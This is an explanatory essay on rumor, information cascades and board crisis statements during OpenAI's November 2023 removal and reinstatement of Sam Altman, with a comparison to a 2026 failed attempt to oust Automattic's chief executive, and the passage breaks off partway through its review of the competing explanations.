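# Information cascades and rumor in fast-moving AI leadership crises

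## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and the terms needed to explain it

A leadership crisis at an AI company is a contest over who will run the company, and it can end in less than a week. Employees, investors, business partners and government officials have to take a side, or visibly decline to, before anyone has established what happened. They rely on a mix of rumor, press reports and what others seem to be doing. The best-documented case comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, and the company announced his return the following Tuesday night.

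Hardly any of the people who brought Altman back knew why the directors had removed him. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public announcement, GeekWire reported. The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, and no court overruled them, but they gave way within days, after nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave. So employees' beliefs about one another probably mattered at least as much as their beliefs about Altman.

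### From 16 to 21 November

Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* dates the decision to Thursday 16 November. That day, four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The four (called "the board" below) were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They told Murati that night, which left her less than a day to prepare.

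At noon Pacific time on Friday, the board told Altman he was fired, and OpenAI immediately announced it on its website. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, found that Murati had called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. In the same post, OpenAI (2023) announced that Greg Brockman, the company's president, would step down as chairman of the board but keep his job. Brockman quit within hours. By that night, Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had also resigned. Over the weekend, Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would follow.

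Talks about Altman's return began within a day. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) logged that weekend's press reports, and Saturday's differed on what would happen next. The Verge reported that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and reinstate Altman, then wavered past a 5 p.m. deadline. Forbes reported that investors were planning to force Altman's reinstatement, and The New York Times that Altman and Brockman were pitching a new start-up. Microsoft was meanwhile preparing a place for anyone who left OpenAI. At 8:25 that evening, Nadella forwarded Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, saying that the company's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

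On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters, where Murati and other executives were pressing the board to reinstate both men and then resign. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and said it stood by its decision to remove Altman. Murati had warned Altman by text, "Sam this is very bad," a line that became an internet joke after jurors saw it in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

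On Monday 20 November, staff sent the board a letter saying they might quit and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Field reports that more than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, eventually signed it. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had put his name to the dismissal four days earlier, also signed.

Negotiations over the next board took up Tuesday. Altman proposed three directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the firing. OpenAI announced the agreement late that night. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had voted Altman out to remain on the board (Fortune, 2024).

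### Who could decide, and who could make a decision stick

Under OpenAI's rules, the matter should have ended on Friday. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 its leaders created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and they left the nonprofit's directors in control of both. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares. The idea was that people with no money at stake would put the mission first, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all humanity. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so four signatures were enough.

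Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. Its 2019 investment gave it a right of approval over "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure, but the board did not consult it before dismissing Altman. Microsoft did have leverage, because it supplied OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since written that the company relied on a single provider at the time. According to Forbes, the investors' plan that Saturday included getting Microsoft to join in threatening to cut off the supply.

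The offer to the staff probably mattered more. Nadella later confirmed under oath that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, because it would have to match the employees' pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them. He called the plan "definitely not my preferred thing," but he was more worried that the researchers would go to a competitor. Employees who believed Microsoft would honor the offer could threaten to leave OpenAI without expecting to lose a fortune.

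OpenAI employees also stood to make a lot of money by selling shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was due to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and The Information reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk. Many employees therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back, regardless of whether he had been candid. Money may not have been their motive, since someone who simply admired Altman would have acted the same way.

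The board's authority depended on people who were waiting to see whether others accepted it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. Shear, the board's own choice as replacement chief executive, threatened to step down unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind," because in Toner's view Murati's own support would have legitimized the decision.

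Microsoft also had more influence over the choice of the new board than its formal role gave it. Nadella objected to two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. He testified that Altman had started those discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board did have that formal power, but when Altman presented his final list to the Microsoft executives, he asked, "can you guys live with it?", which suggests that their approval mattered.

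### Terms for what people did

Everyday speech would call much of this herd behavior, and the word covers several processes that work differently.

A *private signal* is evidence that one person holds and others cannot see. Murati had a strong one. According to Toner's testimony, her complaints about Altman had materially advanced the board's concerns, and she seemed uninterested in telling her team this. Most of the staff had no comparable evidence and had to rely on the announcement, their own experience of working under Altman, and one another.

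An *information cascade* is a sequence in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices, so that later choices add no new information. An engineer who had doubts about Altman but signed the staff letter because several hundred colleagues already had, and they seemed unlikely to all be wrong, would have been part of a cascade. Her reasoning would be sensible, but the next reader would count her signature as further evidence without knowing about her doubts.

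A *run* is a rush to leave in which each person goes because others are going. A researcher who preferred to stay at OpenAI, but got ready to move to Microsoft because they didn't want to work in a laboratory without colleagues, would have been joining a run, even if they had no opinion about Altman.

That weekend, people got their news mostly through rumors and leaks. A *rumor* is an unverified but possibly true claim that people pass on to make sense of an unclear and important situation. The board's announcement gave few details, so users of the social network X traded theories about what Altman must have done. A *leak* is non-public information that someone gives to a reporter or posts online without authorization. On Saturday, for example, Axios quoted from a memo that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had sent to employees. A leak that a reporter publishes after hearing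 it from two good sources can easily become a rumor when thousands of people repeat it with no means of checking it.

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. On Friday night employees were telling Altman and Brockman privately that they would resign, but each could only guess how many others were doing the same, and few people will quit based on a guess. The staff letter made these private intentions common knowledge, because once it had circulated, all the employees could see how many were ready to leave and knew that their colleagues could see it too.

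People in a cascade follow the crowd because it may know something they don't, while people in a run follow it because standing apart may hurt them whatever the truth is. An OpenAI employee who resigned alone would have given up her job and her unvested shares for nothing, and one who stayed behind alone would have held shares in an empty company. People may also follow a crowd because it, or whoever leads it, may punish dissent. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was on the losing side and was describing other people's motives, so her statement does not establish how common the fear was. But the fear was reasonable once his return looked likely.

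The size of the staff letter is weak evidence of whether the board had judged Altman correctly, because a signature doesn't show why someone signed. The signer's reason also affects what would have changed her mind. Someone who was relying on her colleagues' judgment might have reconsidered if the board had published solid evidence. That evidence would have mattered much less to someone who feared being left behind, because she needed assurance that enough others would stay. Someone afraid of reprisals needed a way to answer in secret.

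### The evidence from *Musk v. Altman*

For more than two years, accounts of those days relied mainly on anonymous sources and on what the participants chose to tell reporters. A lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 over a different matter changed that. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in April and May 2026.

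Musk's lawyers used the events of 2023 to try to make jurors doubt Altman's honesty. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that former directors testified they had removed him over a pattern of behavior concerning candor and resistance to oversight. Toner, McCauley, Nadella and Altman gave evidence, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* lists Sutskever, Brockman and Taylor among the other witnesses. Murati did not appear in person, but the court played her recorded deposition. The exhibits included 78 text messages that she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning, as the board was turning to Shear.

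On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and their verdict settled none of the questions about the firing, including whether the board had been right about Altman. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

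The messages are better evidence than the testimony for reconstructing the weekend. People wrote them hour by hour without knowing how things would end, whereas the witnesses were recalling events from two and a half years before and had reputations to protect. But lawyers selected the messages, and GeekWire cautioned that the batch it read before the trial was a partial record, which Musk's side had chosen to support its claims. A text also proves only that somebody wrote it, not that what it says is true. In one of the 78 messages, Altman asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back." That fits The Verge's report from Saturday that the directors had agreed in principle to reinstate him, and makes the report much more credible than it was at the time, but it is still Altman's description, in the middle of a negotiation, of what the other side had told him.

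## What the board announced and what it withheld

OpenAI's board and executives issued four written statements about Altman's removal between noon on Friday and the early hours of Monday, none of which named a specific thing he had done. The board wrote two. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote another, and Shear wrote the last after the board made him interim chief executive.

### The statements in order

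The board published Friday's post on OpenAI's website, so most employees read the same announcement as reporters and competitors. The directors wrote that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid" with them, that this had hindered their work, and that they had lost confidence in him. This ruled out the voluntary departure that boards often let a chief executive claim. The directors did not say what he had not been candid about, so the wording could have referred to hiding a fraud or to being evasive about staffing. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that some observers took the stern language as a sign of something beyond the disputes over speed and safety that the press was already describing.

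Much of the post covered other things, such as Murati's qualifications and the nonprofit's history. OpenAI also predicted a "seamless" transition, but Brockman resigned within hours, which gave employees an early reason to doubt that the directors were in control. The post did not work as a holding statement, a short first statement that gives the confirmed facts and says when more will follow. The directors promised no further information, so nobody had a reason to wait for it.

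Microsoft was also guessing at the board's reasons. Nadella publicly affirmed his commitment "to Mira and the team" on Friday, and the company declined to comment on the charge about candor, according to Fortune (2023). Early on Sunday, Scott was still offering Microsoft's communications chief "our best understanding of what was going on." In his email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), he first gave a personal explanation, that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, his boss.

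At an emergency meeting on Friday afternoon, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover." He said it was not, and that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. The Information reported the exchange from a transcript, and *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a running collection of press excerpts, includes it. Sutskever's answer about the mission suggested a concern with safety, and some employees concluded that he thought Altman was commercializing the technology too fast.

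The next morning Lightcap ruled that reading out in a memo to staff, which Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed in full. He stated "definitively" that the board had not acted in response to malfeasance or anything related to finance, business, safety, security or privacy, and called the cause a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board." He based this on several conversations with the directors, but they did not sign the memo, and Axios noted that they had been silent since midday on Friday.

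The memo was probably meant to calm people, and it may have done so. It also ruled out nearly every reason that would have justified firing a chief executive without notice, and left one that sounded as if mediation could resolve it. Lightcap told staff that management shared their concerns about the process and that the announcement "took us all by surprise," though Murati had known since Thursday night. By Saturday night Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, was telling employees that the company was "optimistic" about Altman's return. Staff were now getting most of their official information from executives who wanted the board's decision reversed.

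The board issued its second statement on Sunday, in what The New York Times described as a memo to employees. The directors called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI," and wrote that Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This ruled out reinstatement, at least formally. "Behavior" was a broader charge than a lack of candor, but the directors still gave no example. Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this," and Field thinks she meant this statement.

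Shear posted on X early on Monday that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He did not say what the reasoning was. He promised to hire an independent investigator and produce a full report within 30 days, and he conceded that the process and communications around the removal had been handled "very badly." The board's own appointee had thus agreed with its critics about the process and ruled out the explanation most favorable to the directors, that they had acted to keep a dangerous technology safe.

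By Monday morning, an attentive employee could name half a dozen reasons for the firing that had been ruled out. The only specifics that reached the staff came secondhand. Kali Hays of Business Insider reported that Sutskever had relayed two explanations, purportedly from the board: Altman had given two people the same project, and he had told two directors different things about the same member of staff. One of Hays's sources said the explanations made no sense to employees and were badly received. That is a single anonymous account, but the reaction is easy to believe, because if the complaint was about a long pattern of small deceptions, any two examples would look petty.

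### Why the directors said so little

The directors kept their plans secret before the announcement because they feared how Altman would respond. Toner said on *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that they expected him to do everything he could to undermine the board as soon as he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he sent a 52-page memo of his concerns only to the independent directors because he believed Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions disappear. The short notice the directors gave Murati and Microsoft is consistent with this fear. But the directors acted at noon on Friday, so fear of being stopped can't explain their silence over the next three days.

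During that period, according to The Wall Street Journal, executives pressed the directors for about 40 minutes for examples of Altman's lack of candor, and the directors refused, citing legal reasons. An employer that publicly accuses a named person of lying risks a defamation suit, and lawyers routinely advise saying as little as possible. Both sides had litigation in mind. Altman texted Murati that weekend that the directors might be "ramped up for crazy lawsuits" against him, and Reuters reported on Monday that some investors were exploring legal action against the board. Saying little would not have protected the board from the investors, though, because their complaint would have been that the board was destroying the company's value.

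The directors also had sources to protect. By some accounts, Murati had given Sutskever screenshots and other documents for his memo. Hagey describes directors who felt they could not reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from her. Murati was the executive best placed to vouch for the decision, but she did not volunteer to do so. By Sunday she was working to reverse it, while the directors still kept her role confidential.

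The old board may also have said little because it expected a quiet handover and saw no need to prepare a defense. OpenAI (2023) announced in December that Taylor and Summers, two members of the new board, had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. When the company summarized the findings in March 2024, it said the old board had not anticipated that the firing would destabilize OpenAI. The word "seamless" in Friday's post also suggests that the board expected a smooth transition.

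Fear of Altman is the best supported of these reasons, because Toner and Sutskever both described it and their behavior in 2023 is consistent with it. The legal reason rests on anonymous sources. The former directors who have spoken since were all on the losing side, and they had an interest in making their silence look forced.

The directors' critics mostly objected to the manner of the firing. David Goldman of CNN conceded that dismissing Altman might have been logical, but he argued that doing it abruptly and opaquely, without warning major partners, risked more harm than keeping him. In the staff letter, employees complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations despite many requests. The letter also repeated Toner's reply to executives who warned that the firing could bring the company down: "That would actually be consistent with the mission."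 Her reply was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's charter, but to employees who had heard almost nothing else from the board, it must have sounded like indifference to whether they had jobs.

The critics' argument is stronger for the period from Friday evening onward. Caution protected the directors from a damages award but did nothing about the more likely risk that everybody they needed would side with Altman.

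### What experiments show about crisis statements

Researchers have tested whether organizations do better by breaking bad news themselves, a tactic called "stealing thunder." The name comes from courtroom research in which mock jurors were more lenient when a lawyer revealed a damaging fact about his own client before the other side did. *Stealing thunder* (2005), by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, applied the idea to organizations. Participants read about an organization in crisis, in which either the organization or another party disclosed the problem first. They rated the organization as more credible and the crisis as less severe when the organization went first.

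Later studies found that the effect depends on certain conditions. In *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin*, An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe (2012) varied both the timing and the content of the disclosure. When others broke the news, an organization protected its reputation better by apologizing than by giving only the facts. When it broke the news itself, giving only the facts worked about as well as apologizing. In a courtroom setting, Lara Dolnik and colleagues (2003) found that the benefit of disclosing first vanished once the opposing lawyer told jurors that the disclosure had been a tactic.

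OpenAI's board followed this research's recommendation on timing but not on content. No reporter had the story before noon on Friday. But while the organizations in these experiments disclosed the damaging fact itself, the directors announced their judgment of Altman and withheld the facts behind it, which left others free to supply their own. The announcement was also about Altman's failings, whereas many employees thought the harmful event was the board's decision to fire him, and the board admitted nothing about that.

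Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory is the most widely used theory of what an organization should say in a crisis. Coombs sorts crises by how much responsibility the public assigns to the organization, from disasters in which it is a victim, to accidents, to harm it could have prevented. The more responsibility people assign, the more accommodating the response should be, from denial to minimizing to apology and compensation. Coombs advises organizations to first tell people what they need to know to protect themselves and cope. For OpenAI's employees, this would have meant information about their jobs and the pending share sale, and the board's post covered neither.

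Tests of the theory have given it partial support. In *Restoring reputations in times of crisis* (2010), Claeys, Cauberghe and Vyncke showed each of 316 consumers one of three types of crisis and one of three types of response. Preventable crises damaged reputations most, and apologetic responses repaired them most. The theory's central recommendation is to match the response to the crisis, but doing so made no significant difference. Ma and Zhan's 2016 meta-analysis found a strong negative link between the responsibility people assign to an organization and its reputation, and only a weak benefit from the recommended responses. Reputation seems to depend much more on what people believe an organization did than on how it words its response.

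Silence has been studied less. *Silence speaks volumes* (2007), by Donald Ferrin, Peter Kim and colleagues, compared it with apology and denial. Participants watched a recorded job interview in which the applicant faced an accusation about conduct in an earlier job. Earlier experiments by the same group had found that apology works better when the accusation is of incompetence, and denial when it is of dishonesty. In the 2007 study, an applicant who declined to comment did poorly with both kinds of accusation, since he neither disputed his guilt nor signaled that he would change.

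These findings apply only imperfectly to OpenAI. Participants in these studies typically read or watch one message about a stranger and then fill in a questionnaire. Unlike OpenAI's staff, they have no shares at stake, no colleagues posting hearts on X and no offer from Microsoft. The experiments also measure only opinion, and opinion of the board was only one possible reason to sign the staff letter. They are decent evidence that the directors' statements lowered their credibility, but they can't show how many people signed as a result.

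### Thirty-three hours at Automattic

In September 2026 Automattic's board said even less when it tried and failed to remove the company's founder and chief executive, Matt Mullenweg. Automattic owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, and Mullenweg co-created WordPress, the free publishing software behind more than 40% of the web. On Wednesday 9 September the six-member board voted to put him on paid leave and made Mark Davies, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive.

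The directors immediately lost control of the announcement because Mullenweg made it himself. He told the whole company on Slack that Davies had "conspired" with three directors, Ann Dunwoody, Toni Schneider and Sue Decker. He said he had received the resolution 50 minutes before the meeting and had asked for a few hours so a lawyer could review it, but had not been given them. *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'* (Cole, 2026) quotes the replies. Schneider wrote that the board had "decided to ask Matt to step away," gave no reason, and referred questions to Davies and the leadership team. Davies told staff that nothing would change and that Mullenweg would keep his board seat. *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days* (Dina, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the leave to the press and said Davies had the board's full confidence.

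Mullenweg continued to post on X, where he wrote that he supported Davies as interim chief executive and, in the same post, sought a system administrator from outside the company to help him move his "stuff" off its servers, Search Engine Journal reported. Late on Thursday he announced on Slack that the board was "back in agreement" and that he was in control. By Friday someone had deactivated Davies's Slack account. *Automattic's Matt Mullenweg Claims He's Back 'In Control'* (Cole, 2026) cites sources who said the directors had told employees nothing since Wednesday's posts. On Saturday a spokesperson confirmed that Mullenweg was chairman and chief executive "with full support of the board."

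Automattic says the interruption lasted 33 hours and 20 minutes. Schneider and Decker resigned, and Mullenweg removed Dunwoody, dismissed Davies and named a new board later that month. *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by mid-October no director had publicly explained the vote and Mullenweg had not explained how he undid it. A person familiar with BlackRock's investment in Automattic told Roytburg that they had learned of the vote from the news and still did not understand how Mullenweg had reversed it. A summary in *One Week After Board Crisis, Automattic Employees Say They’re Being Kept in the Dark* (2026) said that a week after the vote, employees' questions on Slack were going unanswered and the company had shut down an internal anonymous forum.

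Communication probably made little difference to the outcome. Mullenweg said in 2024 that he controlled 84% of the company's votes (Dina, 2026, *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg*). A shareholder with that much power can normally replace directors who defy him, whatever the employees think. Many employees who might have welcomed his removal had already left, since 159 people took a buyout he offered in 2024 to staff who disagreed with him. He may have persuaded the directors, and he told staff he hoped much of it had been "a misunderstanding," but the directors would have known during any such talks that he could probably replace them.

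Automattic's directors may also have had a more concrete legal reason for silence than OpenAI's. The hosting company WP Engine was suing Automattic and Mullenweg, and had asked a judge to penalize them over missing messages. Nobody outside knows whether the lawsuit prompted the vote, but WP Engine could have cited any criticism of Mullenweg's conduct that the directors published in its next filing.

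Altman had no such votes. Once the board had removed him, he held no formal power at OpenAI and could return only if other people insisted on it, so what the staff believed mattered far more in his case. But Automattic's board reversed itself even faster, without any known staff revolt. The speed of OpenAI's reversal in 2023 is therefore not by itself evidence that the board's silence caused it.

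### Would a fuller statement have saved the decision?

There are good reasons to think the directors would have kept control if, on Friday afternoon, they had published two pages of dated incidents with supporting documents and explained what would happen to the share sale. Few employees had committed themselves by then. Three senior researchers resigned that night, but the public show of hearts for Altman came on Saturday and the letter on Monday. Most staff also had little evidence of their own, so facts might have persuaded them.

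Corroboration was available too. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked under Altman for two years, wrote publicly that week that Altman had lied to him on various occasions. The claim came from one former employee, and there was no official account for it to support, so it had little visible effect. It might have carried more weight in a documented list of five or six examples. A full account would also have given Shear what he asked for, and he might then have defended the board on Monday instead of criticizing it.

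However, the two people at OpenAI who knew the most both signed the letter. Murati, who had supplied part of the evidence, signed first, even though she had texted Altman the night before it went out that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Sutskever had written the 52-page memo. If he signed despite knowing the full case, a two-page summary probably would not have persuaded 700 people with shares to sell and jobs waiting at Microsoft to stay with the board. Dave Lee, a Bloomberg columnist, reached a similar conclusion at the time, arguing that whether the directors had been justified mattered less than the fact that a popular founder could overturn their decision almost at once.

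A detailed statement would also have carried risks. Altman could have contested each incident, and every one he explained away would have weakened the rest. Sutskever's two examples were poorly received, which suggests that a detailed statement would have been too. Naming Murati as a source without her consent might have turned her against the board on Friday instead of Sunday.

The two reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because both came after the staff had begun to turn against the board. Sutskever wrote on Monday that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, and that he would do everything he could "to reunite the company." He did not write that the charge against Altman was false. He seems to have changed his mind about the firing's effect on OpenAI, which had not yet appeared on Friday afternoon. His reversal shows that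 evidence could not keep people on the board's side once their colleagues were leaving, but not that it would have failed before then.

The timing of the board's account would have mattered as much as its content, and Murati's signature perhaps more than either. On Friday, a documented account that she had agreed to sign would have had a fair chance of keeping most of the staff in place while they made up their minds. By Sunday night, even a complete account would probably have come too late. Without her signature, the staff would have had to weigh the word of four directors, three of whom did not work at the company, against that of a chief executive they knew and mostly liked. There is no sign that, before announcing the decision, the directors made sure she would defend it.

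## The rival explanations that circulated, and what later evidence showed

Because the board gave no example of Altman's lack of candor, people inside and outside OpenAI came up with their own explanations. Six circulated widely within a week: a dangerous scientific discovery, a dispute over safety or speed, Altman's plan for a chip company, hidden financial misconduct, a plot by followers of a philanthropic movement, and a pattern of dishonesty toward the board. Documents and sworn testimony now support the last one best, though most of the others were partly true.

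### How rumors form

In 1946 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman wrote that the amount of rumor varies with the importance of the subject times the ambiguity of the evidence, or R ≈ i × a. They called this the basic law of rumor. Because the two factors multiply, there should be no rumor when the subject doesn't matter to people or when they already know the facts. Both factors were high for OpenAI's staff that weekend, since their jobs and shares depended on a decision that nobody had explained to them.

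Researchers who study online rumor still start from this formula, for example in *Rumors Have Rules*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. But Allport and Postman had no rumor data to support it. They adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions. Two decades later, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani noted in his encyclopedia entry *Rumor* that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship.

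The best early test took place in a girls' school. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumor that someone had stolen examination papers. In some classes, the principal then interrupted the lesson and took a girl away without explanation. The rumor spread at nearly twice the rate among girls who had seen this. In that confusing situation, it also spread much more when the issue was important to them. This fits the formula, but comparing important and unimportant issues only under confusing conditions can't show whether the two factors multiply or add.

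Later evidence cast doubt on the role of importance. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow reviewed the research in 1988 and found studies in which people were more inclined to spread rumors they considered unimportant. Steele, Smith and McBroom (1999) give the likely reason in *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications*: people who pass on an important rumor risk others' resentment if it proves false. Rosnow kept importance and uncertainty as factors but added anxiety and belief in the rumor.

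The evidence that anxiety spreads rumors is mixed. Anthony (1973), in *Anxiety and Rumor*, gave rumors to four groups of eight people, who rated the topics as about equally important. The groups that had scored high on an anxiety test passed the rumors on more. DiFonzo and Bordia (2002), in *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, surveyed communications executives and found that importance affected rumor activity by making people anxious. But Pezzo and Beckstead, in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, studied rumors about a student's sudden death from meningitis and about the sniper shootings around Washington, DC, and found that belief in a rumor predicted whether people repeated it, while anxiety mostly did not. Allport and Postman's two factors are therefore a decent guide to when rumors will appear but a poor guide to which ones people will repeat.

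*Rumors during organizational change* describes the study closest to OpenAI's situation, also run by Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia. They surveyed employees four times at a division of a manufacturer that was cutting half its workforce. The more anxious and uncertain employees passed on a larger share of the rumors they heard. Talking didn't calm them, since those who heard more rumors before the first survey were more anxious and uncertain by the second. Employees who trusted management spread rumors mainly when they were anxious or uncertain, while those who distrusted it spread them regardless. If OpenAI's employees behaved similarly, a reassuring memo would have reduced rumor-spreading only among those who still trusted its author.

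Shibutani thought of rumor more as a group's attempt to solve a problem than as a message that degrades in transmission. When people want more news than official sources supply, they pool what they know, drop what seems implausible and settle on the most convincing version. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, give an example from the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. One theory was that the Allies had sprayed the city with a fine mist of gasoline. Another, which was correct, was that the bomb released energy by splitting small particles.

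This kind of collective guessing can be accurate. American soldiers in the South Pacific in the Second World War checked what they heard and dropped details that officials denied, so many of their rumors became more accurate as they spread. RIT's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* cites a finding by DiFonzo and Bordia that most workplace rumors are 95 percent accurate. That figure comes from employees' and public relations professionals' reports of their own experience, and it probably overstates the accuracy of rumors in general. In a survey that Bordia and colleagues ran at an Australian hospital, nearly half of the 776 rumors were about the effects of a reorganization on people's jobs. Events soon confirm or refute a rumor about layoffs, but the rumors at OpenAI were about why four people had made a decision, which nobody else could check.

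Shibutani also found that intensely excited people become less critical and accept whatever fits the mood. People also interpret new events in light of familiar ones. On Saturday, Fortune (2023) compared Altman to Steve Jobs, who left Apple in 1985 and returned more than a decade later, and predicted that Altman was sure to have a second act. Readers who accepted the comparison already had a story in which the directors were wrong and the founder would return.

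Allport and Postman treated ambiguity as part of the situation, but *How idle is idle talk* (2007) argues that people who discuss rumors often create the ambiguity themselves. There are signs of this at OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that after the firing, she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Her account is secondhand, but such calls might explain why employees asked Sutskever about a coup that same afternoon. OpenAI had also limited what former employees could say. Under exit agreements described by Fortune, they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman later acknowledged the clause but said OpenAI had never used it to take anything back. Former employees were the people best placed to confirm or contradict the board's charge, and the clause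 still gave them a strong reason to keep quiet.

### What Microsoft's leaders believed on Sunday morning

Kevin Scott's email of 19 November went to Nadella, Brad Smith and three colleagues, and *Why Sam Altman was fired* reproduces the full text.

Scott attributed the firing to two grievances of Sutskever's, the first of which was about computing power. OpenAI's research division trained new models, while its applied division ran ChatGPT and sold access to the models. Both needed more people and more GPUs, the chips that do the computing. The applied division's success had drawn resources toward it, and researchers resented having to wait for more. Scott thought the researchers were mistaken, because OpenAI could never have afforded so many chips without the products.

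The second grievance was personal. Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever, and put him in charge of the main research directions. Scott wrote that Pachocki had since made "truly stunning progress" on a problem Sutskever had been trying to solve for years, and that Sutskever had a very hard time with Pachocki's success.

Scott continued that in a normal company, an unhappy employee has to accept the boss's decision or quit. But Sutskever was also a director, and Scott thought the other directors were easily persuaded. He described two of them, presumably Toner and McCauley, as "effective altruism folks." Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Scott wrote that the two would have liked unlimited money to build AGI-like systems "just to study and ponder,"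 and that none of the directors had enough experience running things.

Scott's email did not consider whether Altman had misled the directors, which was the one reason the board had given, and it sided with Altman on both of Sutskever's grievances. Scott seems to have relied heavily on Altman's side for information, since he knew what researchers had been telling Altman and Brockman in private. If the firing was the work of a resentful scientist and naive directors, Microsoft had little reason to hesitate before offering Altman a job, which Nadella did that night.

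Later evidence suggests that Scott had the events right, but that jealousy was an incomplete explanation. Press reports from late 2023 confirm that Pachocki's promotion that fall upset Sutskever, but they also say he told his fellow directors that it was part of a long pattern in which Altman set employees against each other and promised the same responsibilities to two people. The timing also counts against jealousy as the main cause. RTÉ reported that Sutskever testified he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, while Bloomberg Government described it as a year of thinking about his concerns. Either way, he had started well before the promotion, which may have hardened his view of Altman but can't have created it.

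### The six explanations against the evidence

OpenAI's new board announced the results of the WilmerHale review in March 2024. The law firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. According to OpenAI's summary, the firing followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The lawyers concluded that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

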